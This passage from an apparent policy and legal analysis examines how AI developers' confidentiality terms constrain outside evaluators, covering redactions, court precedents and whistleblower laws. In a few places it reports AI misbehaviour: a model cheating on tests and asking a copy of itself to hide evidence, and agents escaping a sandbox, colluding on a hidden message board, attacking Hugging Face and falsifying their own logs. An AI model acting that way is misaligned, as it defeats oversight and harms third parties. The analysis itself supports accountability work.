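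METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. The company could redact the rest or have METR anonymise it. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some interesting supporting details without any note.

The lack of a veto protects an evaluator's conclusions much better than the evidence for them. Suppose METR had learned that one of the four companies changed a risk threshold shortly before launch (finding C). The company could have kept the change out of the report. METR could still have reached a gloomier conclusion about the industry, but it couldn't have told readers why, or which company was responsible.

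Any company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its first non-public fact. The report names the four companies that stayed, so readers cannot tell from it whether any others took part and left.

METR also withheld some things voluntarily. In a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It linked these choices to its need for good working relationships. A better contract wouldn't remove that need, because the company would still decide whom to invite next time.

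The pilot's terms did not become the norm. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the text. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considered neither number reliable. METR also reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had found that incident itself and told METR about it, which METR presented as a good sign about OpenAI's monitoring. An approval right doesn't stop all bad news, but a company can more easily approve bad news about its model when the same report praises the company for catching it.

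### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate at its offices. They spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI added two of the visits so the investigators could clear up questions and fill gaps in the data.

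The investigators published many findings that were embarrassing to OpenAI. They reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and some had worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact anything else that was non-public, which covered nearly everything they had seen.

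OpenAI used this power mainly on details. Citing intellectual property, it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, down from more than 100 in the investigators' confidential report to OpenAI. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, marking these with curly brackets. This is a clever compromise, but readers can't check a paraphrase as they can a quotation, and the investigators admitted that they weren't always sure what the original meant.

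OpenAI's feedback also went beyond redaction. METR had said in its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that the company's review did not change their tone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR said it had edited emphasis and tone, among other things, in response to OpenAI's comments, though it stood by its conclusions. It also said that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it had worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

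The scope of the investigation probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI published its own report on the same day the investigators published theirs, and they did not see it beforehand. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, highlighted the most damaging fact in OpenAI's report: the company didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

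Like findings C and D, that fact is about how the company handled a danger, and the outside investigators had no mandate to look for it. The public learned it because OpenAI chose to publish it. OpenAI chose not to publish the instructions it had given the agents, which Forlini noted were missing from its report. A narrow scope can have the same effect as a confidentiality clause, since a company has no need to suppress what nobody was allowed to investigate.

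### What companies say about their own terms

The best evidence from the companies' side is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which asked what publication arrangements applied to outside tests of a particular model. OpenAI answered for o3 and chose four options, including two under which evaluators publish for themselves. It also said that it publishes excerpts from evaluators' reports, which the two sides agree on or write together, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. In some cases it writes its own summary of an evaluator's main findings and shows it to the evaluator before release. OpenAI also said that it had paid some outside consultants, but that payment did not depend on what they found.

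OpenAI did not select the option for a commitment to reproduce an evaluator's report without redactions. It also did not select "Findings remain internal", which implies that something from every outside evaluation of o3 became public. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company can publish a fair summary of an evaluator's "key findings" and still leave out the one that worries the evaluator most.

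xAI, with no outside testing to report, skipped the question about publication. A company that hires no evaluators can truthfully say that it has never censored one. A survey that asks only about publication terms would make such a company look no worse than one that let evaluators in and argued with them about redactions.

### Findings that leave no trace

METR's assurances that company review did not change its conclusions all come from reports that companies allowed it to publish, or at least did not block. If an evaluator did twelve evaluations and the companies blocked the four most unfavorable reports, the other eight would appear, and each would truthfully say that the company changed no conclusions. An evaluator that did only eight evaluations and met no interference would leave the same public record. The rate of suppression therefore can't be estimated from published reports, however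 many there are.

The evaluator's own precautions make the gap harder to see. METR has six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest one, only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know which company made it. They refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns its staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information, and tells them not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. This policy (METR, 2026) is sensible protection against leaks, and companies would share less without it. It also means that if a company called off an evaluation halfway through, the public would probably never hear that it had begun.

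Outsiders don't know whom to ask about some companies' evaluations. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, and that it is usually unclear whether those assessors may discuss their work.

An evaluator that expects a refusal may also leave a paragraph out of its draft without asking, so there is no redaction or refusal to report. METR's remarks about the claims it dropped from the pilot are rare direct evidence of this. METR is better placed than most evaluators to take risks because its policy is to take no payment for independent assessments, although it accepts free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. A consultancy that depends on fees from the company it is testing has more reason to be careful and less reason to disclose what it left out.

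None of this shows that companies are burying serious findings. METR has continued to publish criticism, and it lists reports from March and October 2026 on new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. This record is good evidence that these companies tolerate a fair amount of criticism from an evaluator they know well. It is much weaker evidence of how they would treat a finding that could stop a launch or start an official investigation. If a company did suppress such a finding, the public would most likely learn of it through a leak, a subpoena or a lawsuit.

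## How courts read and limit broad definitions

If a company sued an evaluator for disclosing a finding without permission, a judge would have to decide how much of the confidentiality clause to enforce. The most useful precedents concern a slanted oil well, quiet hard drives, a breath tester and a psychiatric report. None concerns an AI model, so the judge would have to reason by analogy.

Judges have limited broad clauses in four ways. They have held companies to the conditions in their own contracts, struck out clauses that reach too far, refused to enforce secrecy that hides wrongdoing, and, in England, weighed secrecy against the public interest. But judges have a strong tendency to enforce contracts that businesses sign.

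### Holding the company to its own conditions

Convolve showed the drive maker Seagate its method for making hard drives fast without the usual clicking noise. Their NDA treated what Convolve disclosed in a meeting as confidential only if Convolve called it confidential at the time and confirmed in writing, within 20 days, exactly what was secret. The parties put the confirmation in writing for their first meeting, in October 1998, but Convolve sent none after two presentations in 1999. No deal followed, and Convolve sued.

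In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court that handles patent cases, ruled for Seagate on the trade secret claims. For seven of the fifteen secrets still in dispute, Convolve had never sent the written confirmation its contract with Seagate required, so Seagate had no duty to keep them confidential. A Seagate employee had testified that he thought everything was confidential, but the court held that his private belief couldn't change the contract's terms.

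Convolve also argued that Seagate owed it a general duty of confidence, whatever the NDA required. The court disagreed, because a written NDA replaces any implied duty on the same subject. This part of the ruling may be more useful to evaluators, because if a contract exempts results on public models from confidentiality, the company can't easily argue that the evaluator should have known to keep them secret anyway. The Federal Circuit left room for implied duties on subjects the contract doesn't cover, and it labelled the decision nonprecedential, so later courts need not follow it.

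The marking argument helps an evaluator only if the contract requires confidential information to be marked. The excerpts from OpenAI's published supplier form contain no such rule, and a judge who reads a catch-all definition literally will conclude that it covers everything. Where a marking rule exists, it could let an evaluator disclose finding C (the changed risk threshold) because someone forgot to mark the draft. It could also allow disclosure of an unmarked description of how to defeat a safety filter, so marking is a poor way to separate safe disclosures from dangerous ones.

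### Striking out a clause that reaches too far

Richard Brown worked for TGS Management, a firm that trades shares by computer, and signed an NDA as a condition of the job. When he later petitioned a court to send a dispute with TGS to arbitration, he attached information about the firm's profits and bonus calculations. The arbitrator found that he had breached the NDA, but a California appeals court reversed that finding in October 2020, according to Littler's *Rare Occurrence California Court Overturns Arbitrators Award*.

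The court relied on section 16600 of California's business code, which voids contracts that restrain people from practising a lawful profession. It held that TGS's confidentiality provisions were so broad that they worked as a hidden non-compete agreement and barred Brown from his field forever. The arbitrator had declined to rule on whether they were legal because nobody could foresee what Brown would do in his next job. *California Court of Appeal Extends the Reach of Section 16600* (2020) explains that the court called this an error and held the provisions void from the start. Brown did not have to show that TGS had used them to block a particular job.

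Lawyers for employers dislike the ruling. Freshfields' *The Risks of Overbroad Confidentiality Commitments* notes that the statute voids a contract only "to that extent" and argues that the court should have removed the excessive part and enforced the rest. Littler argues that *Brown* should be confined to its unusual facts, but also advises employers to check their own definitions. Freshfields' objection fits the statute's wording, but a trial judge in California still has to take the appeals court's reading seriously.

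*Brown* was about an employee, and evaluators are usually organisations or consultants. The statute protects "anyone", so a scientist who tests models as an individual consultant might be in a similar position. If the contract covers every technique the scientist learns for getting past safeguards, and bars using those techniques elsewhere, the scientist can hardly work for another developer without breaching it. An organisation has a weaker case, because the California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should test restraints between businesses by a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the commercial justification. A developer protecting an unreleased model would have plenty of justification.

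Even for an individual, section 16600 protects the freedom to work, and nobody needs to publish finding C to keep testing models. The scientist could publish it only if a court voided the whole clause, and even then trade secret law might protect some of the contents. The two-year term in OpenAI's researcher form also weakens the comparison with *Brown*, because a time limit makes a clause easier to defend.

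### Refusing to enforce silence that hides a wrong

The American case most like an outside evaluation began in April 1967, when the holders of an oil and gas lease in Oklahoma hired Sperry-Sun to survey their well. The contract forbade Sperry-Sun to tell any third party about the survey or the well. The survey showed that the well left the leaseholders' tract at a depth of about 6,800 feet and was drawing oil and gas from under a neighbour's land. An independent contractor had drilled the well, and the leaseholders said the trespass was unintentional. Sperry-Sun's employees told the owners of the neighbouring oil and gas rights about it, and the owners sued and won the proceeds. The leaseholders then sued Sperry-Sun for breaking the confidentiality clause.

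In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972), Sperry-Sun had plainly disclosed survey findings it had promised to keep secret, yet it won. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma and nearby states, called the promise of silence proper and enforceable in general, but ruled for Sperry-Sun because of what the survey found. Oklahoma law gave the gas to the neighbours, and continued silence would have helped the leaseholders take it. The court conceded that the case fitted no established category, since nobody had signed the contract in order to hurt anyone. Oklahoma courts had refused to enforce promises to conceal crimes, and the Tenth Circuit extended that rule to an innocent civil wrong.

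The leaseholders' own conduct also counted against them, because they neither released Sperry-Sun from its promise nor acted on the survey themselves. This could have led Sperry-Sun to think they meant to take advantage of their neighbours. An evaluator with finding D (the ignored recommendation) could make a similar point about the company's inaction, but would also need to show a legal wrong comparable to taking someone's gas. There may be no legal wrong until somebody uses a model's dangerous help, and the evaluator can't warn the people at risk with a private letter because they are the public at large.

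Finding E, where test results contradict what the company told a regulator, fits better. The Tenth Circuit drew on a 1946 California case, *Willig v. Gold*. Willig had hired Gold to find a buyer for his business, and Gold was unhappy with his commission. Gold told Willig's insurer that Willig had been underpaying his premiums, then took a share of the money the insurer recovered. Gold won despite his motives, because an agent has no duty to hide a client's dishonesty from the party it harms. In finding E, that party is the regulator, though the evaluator may not know whether the company lied or made a mistake.

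Courts are even less willing to enforce a clause that expressly bars disclosure to the authorities. Trellis' *Non Disclosure Agreement California* describes *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), in which a California court refused to enforce an agreement that barred disclosure to any "administrative, law enforcement or regulatory agency". OpenAI's published excerpts restrict disclosure to anyone without mentioning regulators, so the company could deny that it meant to keep anything from the authorities.

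Public policy does not always excuse a breach of confidentiality. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee learned that her job was ending and copied about eleven gigabytes of the company's data before she left. She accused the company of defrauding the government and argued that public policy excused the copying. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld the finding that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The court also dismissed her fraud claims and let the company recover part of its legal fees, according to Midpage's *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4*.

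The Ninth Circuit left open whether a public policy exception might protect a whistleblower who took particular documents, but held that none would protect taking files on this scale without selecting among them. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Whistleblowers Not Exempt Confidentiality Agreements* (2011) describes the decision more broadly, as a refusal to create a public policy exception for whistleblowers.

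Sperry-Sun passed on one conclusion from its own work, while Cafasso copied her employer's files in bulk. An evaluator would therefore be safer sending a regulator a short letter about its own test results than a full archive of transcripts and internal documents. That favours findings A, B and E over C, which exists only in a company document. But a company can dispute a short letter more easily.

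### Weighing secrecy against the public interest in England

English courts can allow the disclosure of confidential information in the public interest even when it doesn't reveal a legal wrong. Lion Laboratories made the Intoximeter, which police used to measure drivers' alcohol levels. Two former employees gave the press four internal documents suggesting that faults in the device could have led to wrongful convictions. Lion obtained an injunction, and the Court of Appeal lifted it in *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1984).

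The judges accepted that the documents were confidential and that the employees had taken them unlawfully. They had no proof that the device had led to an innocent driver's conviction, and no evidence of serious misconduct by Lion. Lord Justice Griffiths held that the public interest defence doesn't depend on misconduct. Lord Justice Stephenson thought the public should be able to learn how the device had worked and "how the plaintiffs regard and discharge their responsibility for it". Those words would apply well to finding D, since an ignored warning is evidence of how a company treats its responsibility.

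This was an interim ruling, so the court decided only that the press could publish before a trial. Stephenson also warned that an informer sometimes serves the public better by going to the police or another responsible body than to the press.

In *W v Egdell*, W was in a secure hospital after shooting several neighbours. His solicitors hired Dr Egdell, a psychiatrist, to write an independent report for a hearing about a transfer or conditional discharge. The report was damning, so W withdrew his application. Egdell asked the solicitors to let him show the report to the hospital. They did not agree, but he sent the hospital a copy anyway. W sued and lost, first in the High Court and then in the Court of Appeal (1989).

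Egdell's position resembles an AI evaluator's in many ways. The party under assessment arranged the report, disliked it and shelved it, and the expert thought that people responsible for public safety needed to see it. Finding A (dangerous help from an unreleased model) is the closest match, because only the company and the evaluator can check the danger. But the hospital already had charge of W, whereas the UK AI Security Institute has no such control over a developer's models. Lord Justice Bingham also made clear that Egdell could not have sold his report to a newspaper, or discussed the case in a scholarly article without concealing W's identity.

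English courts have been stricter with some hired outsiders. In *Schering Chemicals v Falkman* (1982; also noted in the digest of *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*), a drug company had hired people to help present it in a good light, and the court granted an injunction to stop them doing the opposite. A developer would compare its evaluator to those advisers, while the evaluator would compare itself to Egdell. The evaluator's argument is much stronger if the contract describes the work as an independent assessment.

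Removing sensitive details can also persuade a court to allow publication. 5RB's *London Regional Transport v Mayor of London* describes a 2001 dispute over a report that criticised plans for a public-private partnership on the London Underground. A judge lifted an injunction against publishing a redacted version, and the Court of Appeal let that decision stand. An evaluator with finding B could similarly publish that a released model gives dangerous help and leave out the prompts and answers. However, these English cases are of little use if American law governs the contract, as it may well do when the developer is American.

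### Enforcing the bargain, and what "legally required" means

In 2010 Martin Marietta and Vulcan, the two largest American producers of crushed stone and similar materials, discussed a friendly merger and exchanged secrets under two confidentiality agreements. Martin feared a leak more than Vulcan did, and its lawyer had tightened the wording of the NDA. In December 2011 Martin launched a hostile bid for Vulcan. Securities rules require a bidder to describe past negotiations, so Martin disclosed them, along with some of Vulcan's confidential information. It argued that the NDA allowed "legally required" disclosures.

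In *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company* (2012), the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected that argument. The NDA allowed such disclosure only in response to an outside demand, such as a subpoena, and only after Martin had warned Vulcan and Martin's lawyers had cut the disclosure to the minimum. No one had made such a demand, and Martin had created its own legal duty to disclose by choosing to bid. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. Potter Anderson's *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Co* explains that the trial judge had found parts of the NDA ambiguous and looked at outside evidence, but the higher court reached the same result from the text alone.

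The NDA in *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Co.* (2012) defined confidential information in terms that resembled the catch-all in an evaluator's agreement. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, the definition covered the information each company handed over and any analyses, studies or notes that the recipient based on it. The case does not help an evaluator that hopes a judge will be reluctant to treat its own analysis as the company's secret.

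Such an exception plainly does not cover a voluntary report. If a law obliges an evaluator to report a danger without being asked, wording like Martin's might not cover that report either, because no outside demand came first. OpenAI's researcher form is looser, but it lets OpenAI take part in the "proceeding", so the company could argue that the exception assumes a proceeding exists.

A legal duty to disclose some information may not override a confidentiality clause that covers related information. In the California case *Sanchez v. County of San Bernadino* (FindLaw, 2009), a county had to disclose a severance agreement but had no duty to disclose the circumstances behind it. The appeals court held that the trial judge was wrong to void the confidentiality clause on public policy grounds. It added that signing the clause had waived any First Amendment right to disclose those circumstances.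 By the same logic, a law that required an evaluator to file its test scores might not free it to add that the company had ignored its warnings.

*Martin Marietta* is consistent with *Lachman*. Martin wanted to use Vulcan's secrets to buy Vulcan, and silence would have hurt nobody outside the deal. An evaluator's best argument against a strict reading of its contract is therefore evidence that silence would injure someone who never signed the contract.

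### What an evaluator could safely disclose

The table assumes a catch-all definition with no helpful carve-out, and leaves aside whistleblower statutes, which can change the answer.

| Finding | Private report to an authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Dangerous help from an unreleased model | Uncertain in the US, where there may be no legal wrong yet. A good argument in England. | Unsafe in both countries. |
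| **B.** The same help from a released model | Uncertain in the US, but stronger if the product breaks a law. A good argument in England. | Risky in the US. Arguable in England without the hazardous details. |
| **C.** A changed risk threshold in an internal draft | Weak, unless the draft shows that the company misled someone. | Weak. |
| **D.** An urgent recommendation that the company ignored | Depends on how serious and how unlawful the danger is. | Risky in the US. Arguable in England if the danger is serious. |
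| **E.** Results that contradict what the company told a regulator | Reasonably safe if the evaluator tells only that regulator and sends only the relevant results. | Risky. |

Only E is close to safe, and only as a private report. Even then, the evaluator relies heavily on a 1972 decision under Oklahoma law and may not know everything the company told the regulator.

The judges in *Lachman* wrote that a ruling against Sperry-Sun would have left others who suspected a crime in a "precarious position," forced either to break the contract and hope that somebody eventually proved the crime, or to keep quiet while it went unnoticed. Evaluators are still in that position for most safety findings, because no court has said which dangers justify disclosure.

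Winning can also take years. The appeals court ruled almost five years after Sperry-Sun's survey, and the Federal Circuit decided Convolve's lawsuit against Seagate nearly thirteen years after it was filed. A company can get an injunction much sooner. The Delaware courts stopped Martin's bid for four months, relying partly on the agreements' terms about irreparable harm. An evaluator silenced for four months could miss the whole period in which a warning about a new AI model would be useful.

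A company can also make disclosure expensive without winning in court. Erhart, a former employee of the bank BofI, sued it for whistleblower retaliation, and the bank countersued him for publishing its confidential information. In *Erhart v BofI* (2017), the court considered thirteen whistleblower defences. It threw out some and let others go forward, so Erhart had to keep litigating.

Suppose a lawyer tells a ten-person nonprofit that it has an 80 per cent chance of winning if sued over disclosing a finding. The defence might still use up a year's budget, and losing might close the organisation. Because the public would get most of the benefit of the disclosure while the nonprofit bore the expense and risk, it may well keep quiet about a finding that a court would have let it report. Without a lawsuit there is no ruling, so the next evaluator's lawyer has to work from the same cases about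 oil wells and breath testers.

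## Which laws override the clause for regulators and whistleblowers

Statutes can remove some of the doubt that the court cases leave, because a legislature can decide in advance which reports a contract may not block. But legislatures mostly had employees in mind, so whether a statute protects an outside evaluator often depends on how it defines a word such as "employee" or "individual".

These laws also offer two kinds of help, and a small nonprofit needs both. Some stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality clause against someone who makes a protected disclosure (a report the statute shields). Others forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal or some other punishment.

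### Fining a company for the clause itself

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and what companies tell investors, can punish a company for a confidentiality clause even if nobody has broken it. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids "any action to impede" an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one.

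A law that only voids the clause helps people who already know their rights. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping NDAs deter employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know this. Companies therefore have a reason to keep writing such NDAs unless doing so costs them money.

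The SEC first enforced the rule in April 2015, against the engineering contractor KBR. KBR required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. Although the SEC knew of no witness the statement had kept from speaking and no case in which KBR had enforced it, KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording. OpenAI's supplier form also requires approval before "any publication or disclosure", and the KBR order suggests that such a requirement can break the rule if it covers reports to the SEC.

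The January 2024 order against J.P. Morgan Securities involved a situation closer to an evaluator's. Between 2020 and 2023, the firm asked retail clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a confidential release. The release allowed clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact the SEC on their own initiative. At least 362 clients signed, and the firm paid $18 million without admitting or denying the findings.

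Those clients were outsiders, so the order supports applying the rule to evaluators too. The order also means permission to answer official questions is not enough. The published part of OpenAI's researcher form has the same gap.

The SEC has applied the rule to privately held companies. In 2023 it fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 over agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024. In September 2024, seven companies agreed to pay more than $3 million in total, mostly over similar waivers. In a January 2025 order, the SEC faulted the investment manager Two Sigma for making departing employees declare that they had not complained to any government agency.

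The rule is of limited use for AI safety because it protects only reports about possible violations of securities law. A developer doesn't break securities law just because its model helps with a biological weapon. The rule would apply if the developer had also misled investors about the danger. This can happen even at a private company, because fraud rules cover private share sales. Only the SEC can impose the penalty, and the rule does not require a developer to keep working with an evaluator who has reported it.

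### Immunity for trade secrets

A developer might claim that an evaluator's report disclosed a trade secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an individual is immune from such a claim if they disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit.

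"Individual" includes an evaluator's employee, and the suspected violation can be of any law, not only securities law. But the immunity applies to claims under trade secret law, so a company could sue for breach of contract instead, and the evaluator would again depend on a judge's view of public policy. The listed officials are also all American, so the text does not cover a report to the UK AI Security Institute.

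The act also requires an employer to mention the immunity, or refer to a policy document that does, in any employee contract that governs confidential information. For this purpose, "employee" includes an individual contractor or consultant. An employer that omits this notice can still sue that person under the act, but cannot recover its legal fees or extra damages for wilful misuse.

A biologist hired by OpenAI as an individual to test a model should therefore get the notice. OpenAI does not owe one to an organisation such as METR, because METR is not an individual. METR's staff might see the notice only in their contracts with METR, and METR does not own the secrets they are most likely to disclose.

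### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Gantt explains in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that the act applies to contracts as well as internal policies, so a developer can't use an NDA to block a report that the act protects. The report may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues.

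The act protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That describes an evaluator's job well, but the evaluator is not the developer's employee. Gantt quotes a critic who lists contractors, consultants and external auditors among the people the act leaves out. If a member of the developer's own safety team read an evaluator's report and thought the danger was severe enough, the act would protect them for sending it to the Attorney General, but it would not protect the evaluator who wrote the report for doing the same.

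A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53, such as a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The employee can also report a specific and substantial danger when no breach has occurred, but only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

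New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves whistleblowing to the state's general statute, section 740 of the Labor Law. Section 740 protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a practice of their employer that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually try to alert the employer before going to a public body.

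Section 740 applies only when the danger comes from the employer's own practice. A consultant whom a developer hires directly could therefore use it to report the developer, but an evaluator's employee could not, because the practice would be the developer's and not their employer's. Section 740 also mainly bans retaliation, so it does not clearly cancel the evaluator's contract with the developer.

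### Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive comes closest to covering outside evaluators. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed people and anyone working under a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A person who has reasonable grounds to believe a report is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a secrecy clause, and no contract can waive that protection.

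The directive also protects organisations that the whistleblower works for or owns. It forbids retaliation such as cancelling a contract for services early, so it covers much of what a developer might do to an evaluator in response to a report, but it does not guarantee that the developer will invite the evaluator back.

Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A person can report through a company's internal channel or directly to an authority, including the European Commission's AI Office, which has its own whistleblowing channel. The authorities must acknowledge a report within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months (Ganz and Koch, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, 2026). The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act or the public faces an imminent danger.

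An evaluator's report must concern a breach, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that ignored a dangerous ability might well be in breach. These duties attach to models on the EU market, so it is less clear whether a report about an unreleased model would qualify. The directive may also do little for an evaluator in California whose contract with a Californian company is under Californian law.

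British law covers more subjects. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety, as long as they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. The danger need not involve a breach of law, and someone other than the worker's employer can be responsible for it. An evaluator therefore could not lawfully punish an employee in London for reporting a developer's model on these grounds.

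The act does much less to override the contract with the developer. Section 43J voids any term that stops a protected disclosure, but only in an agreement between a worker and their employer, so it does not apply to a developer's NDA with an evaluation company. An extended definition of "worker" covers people supplied by a third party, and some embedded assessors might qualify under it as the developer's own workers. Section 43J would then apply to any agreement they signed with the developer.

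Protection also depends on who receives the report. A worker can report to the person responsible for the danger, a lawyer, or a regulator on an official list that sets out which subjects each regulator covers. Britain has no general AI regulator, so an evaluator would need to find a listed one that covers the finding, such as the Health and Safety Executive. The AI Security Institute would understand the finding better, but it has no regulatory powers. Unless ministers add it to the list, a report to it must meet the stricter conditions for other recipients.

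### The evaluator gap in the federal bill

The main attempt at a US federal law is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover reports to federal regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress, as well as to managers who can act on the problem. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double back pay.

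The bill protects a "covered individual", which includes current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an "employer" as someone who pays that individual for work. A scientist whom the developer pays as a consultant to test a model would be covered, but a researcher on an evaluator's salary would not be covered against the developer, because the developer pays the evaluator instead of the researcher, or makes no payment at all, as with METR's independent assessments.

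Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues describe this gap in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (July 2026), written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They point out that evaluators are well placed to notice that a developer has published only its flattering results, designed a test to understate a model's abilities, or misled a regulator.

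On a plain reading, the bill bars the evaluator from dismissing the researcher for reporting a developer to the Attorney General, because the evaluator pays the researcher and is therefore an "employer". But the developer could still cut off the evaluator's access or sue. The bill's ban on contracts that waive its "rights and remedies" would not prevent this, because the bill gives the researcher none against the developer.

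Gitau and colleagues propose three changes to who can use the law:

- Replace "individual" with "person", which in federal law includes organisations.
- Cover anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement.
- Let such people sue in federal court instead of filing a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, where that route doesn't suit them.

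They would also widen "employer" to include any entity that can influence the person's work under a written contract, whether or not it pays them. A separate amendment, modelled on Rule 21F-17, would forbid employers from maintaining agreements that could reasonably be understood to restrict protected reports. Its proposed text still refers to a "covered individual", so it would help evaluators only if Congress also changed the definitions.

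The written-agreement test would leave some people out. If an evaluator was hired to test only a released model and saw no non-public information, finding B might fall outside the wording. Ganz and Koch's guide suggests covering third parties that provide services for assessing or managing critical risks, along with their employees. That would cover the tester of a released model, though perhaps not an academic who does the work uninvited. Sayidali and colleagues want protection for unpaid academics and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and note that the SEC's programme has rewarded outsiders for years.

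Ganz and Koch also warn about "duty speech", speech made as part of someone's job. Some laws do not consistently protect it, so an employer can argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was only doing routine work. The same argument could apply to evaluators, since almost everything they report is part of their job.

### The argument against widening it

Gitau and colleagues support their proposal with two precedents. A 2013 law, now 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, protects employees of a public company's private contractors. In both cases, Congress wanted information from people who worked for contractors rather than directly for the government or the public company.

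The precedents support only part of the proposal. The employees in *Lawson* sued their own employers, which were private firms that advised mutual funds. Section 4712 also mainly protects a contractor's employee from the contractor. An equivalent AI law would protect an evaluator's researcher from the evaluator, which the bill already does. The proposal goes further by making the developer answerable to another organisation's employees.

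A broader law would also put more secrets at risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025) support the bill in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, but warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees steal technical secrets and give them to competitors. This risk may be greater with evaluators, because some test models for several competing developers. But the bill protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and Gitau and colleagues would not protect an evaluator who sold secrets to a rival. Developers also share more with their own employees than with most evaluators.

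The more serious objection is that companies could respond by giving fewer evaluators access. Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report, and they propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A company could rebut the presumption. But many evaluations last only weeks, so if an evaluator made a report during a test, an ordinary decision not to extend the test would probably fall within the 90 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company against starting the test.

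Congress could avoid much of this problem by protecting evaluators from being sued over reports to officials, while leaving companies free to choose their evaluators. Evaluators would still worry about losing access, but they would no longer risk an expensive lawsuit for telling an agency about a danger.

Advocates of stronger protection have given conflicting advice on whether the law should protect going to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure if official channels had failed, were futile, or were too slow for an imminent danger. Ganz and Koch also worked on that proposal, but in their guide from the same month they recommend against such a provision because it would be unprecedented in the US.

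### Where the bill stands

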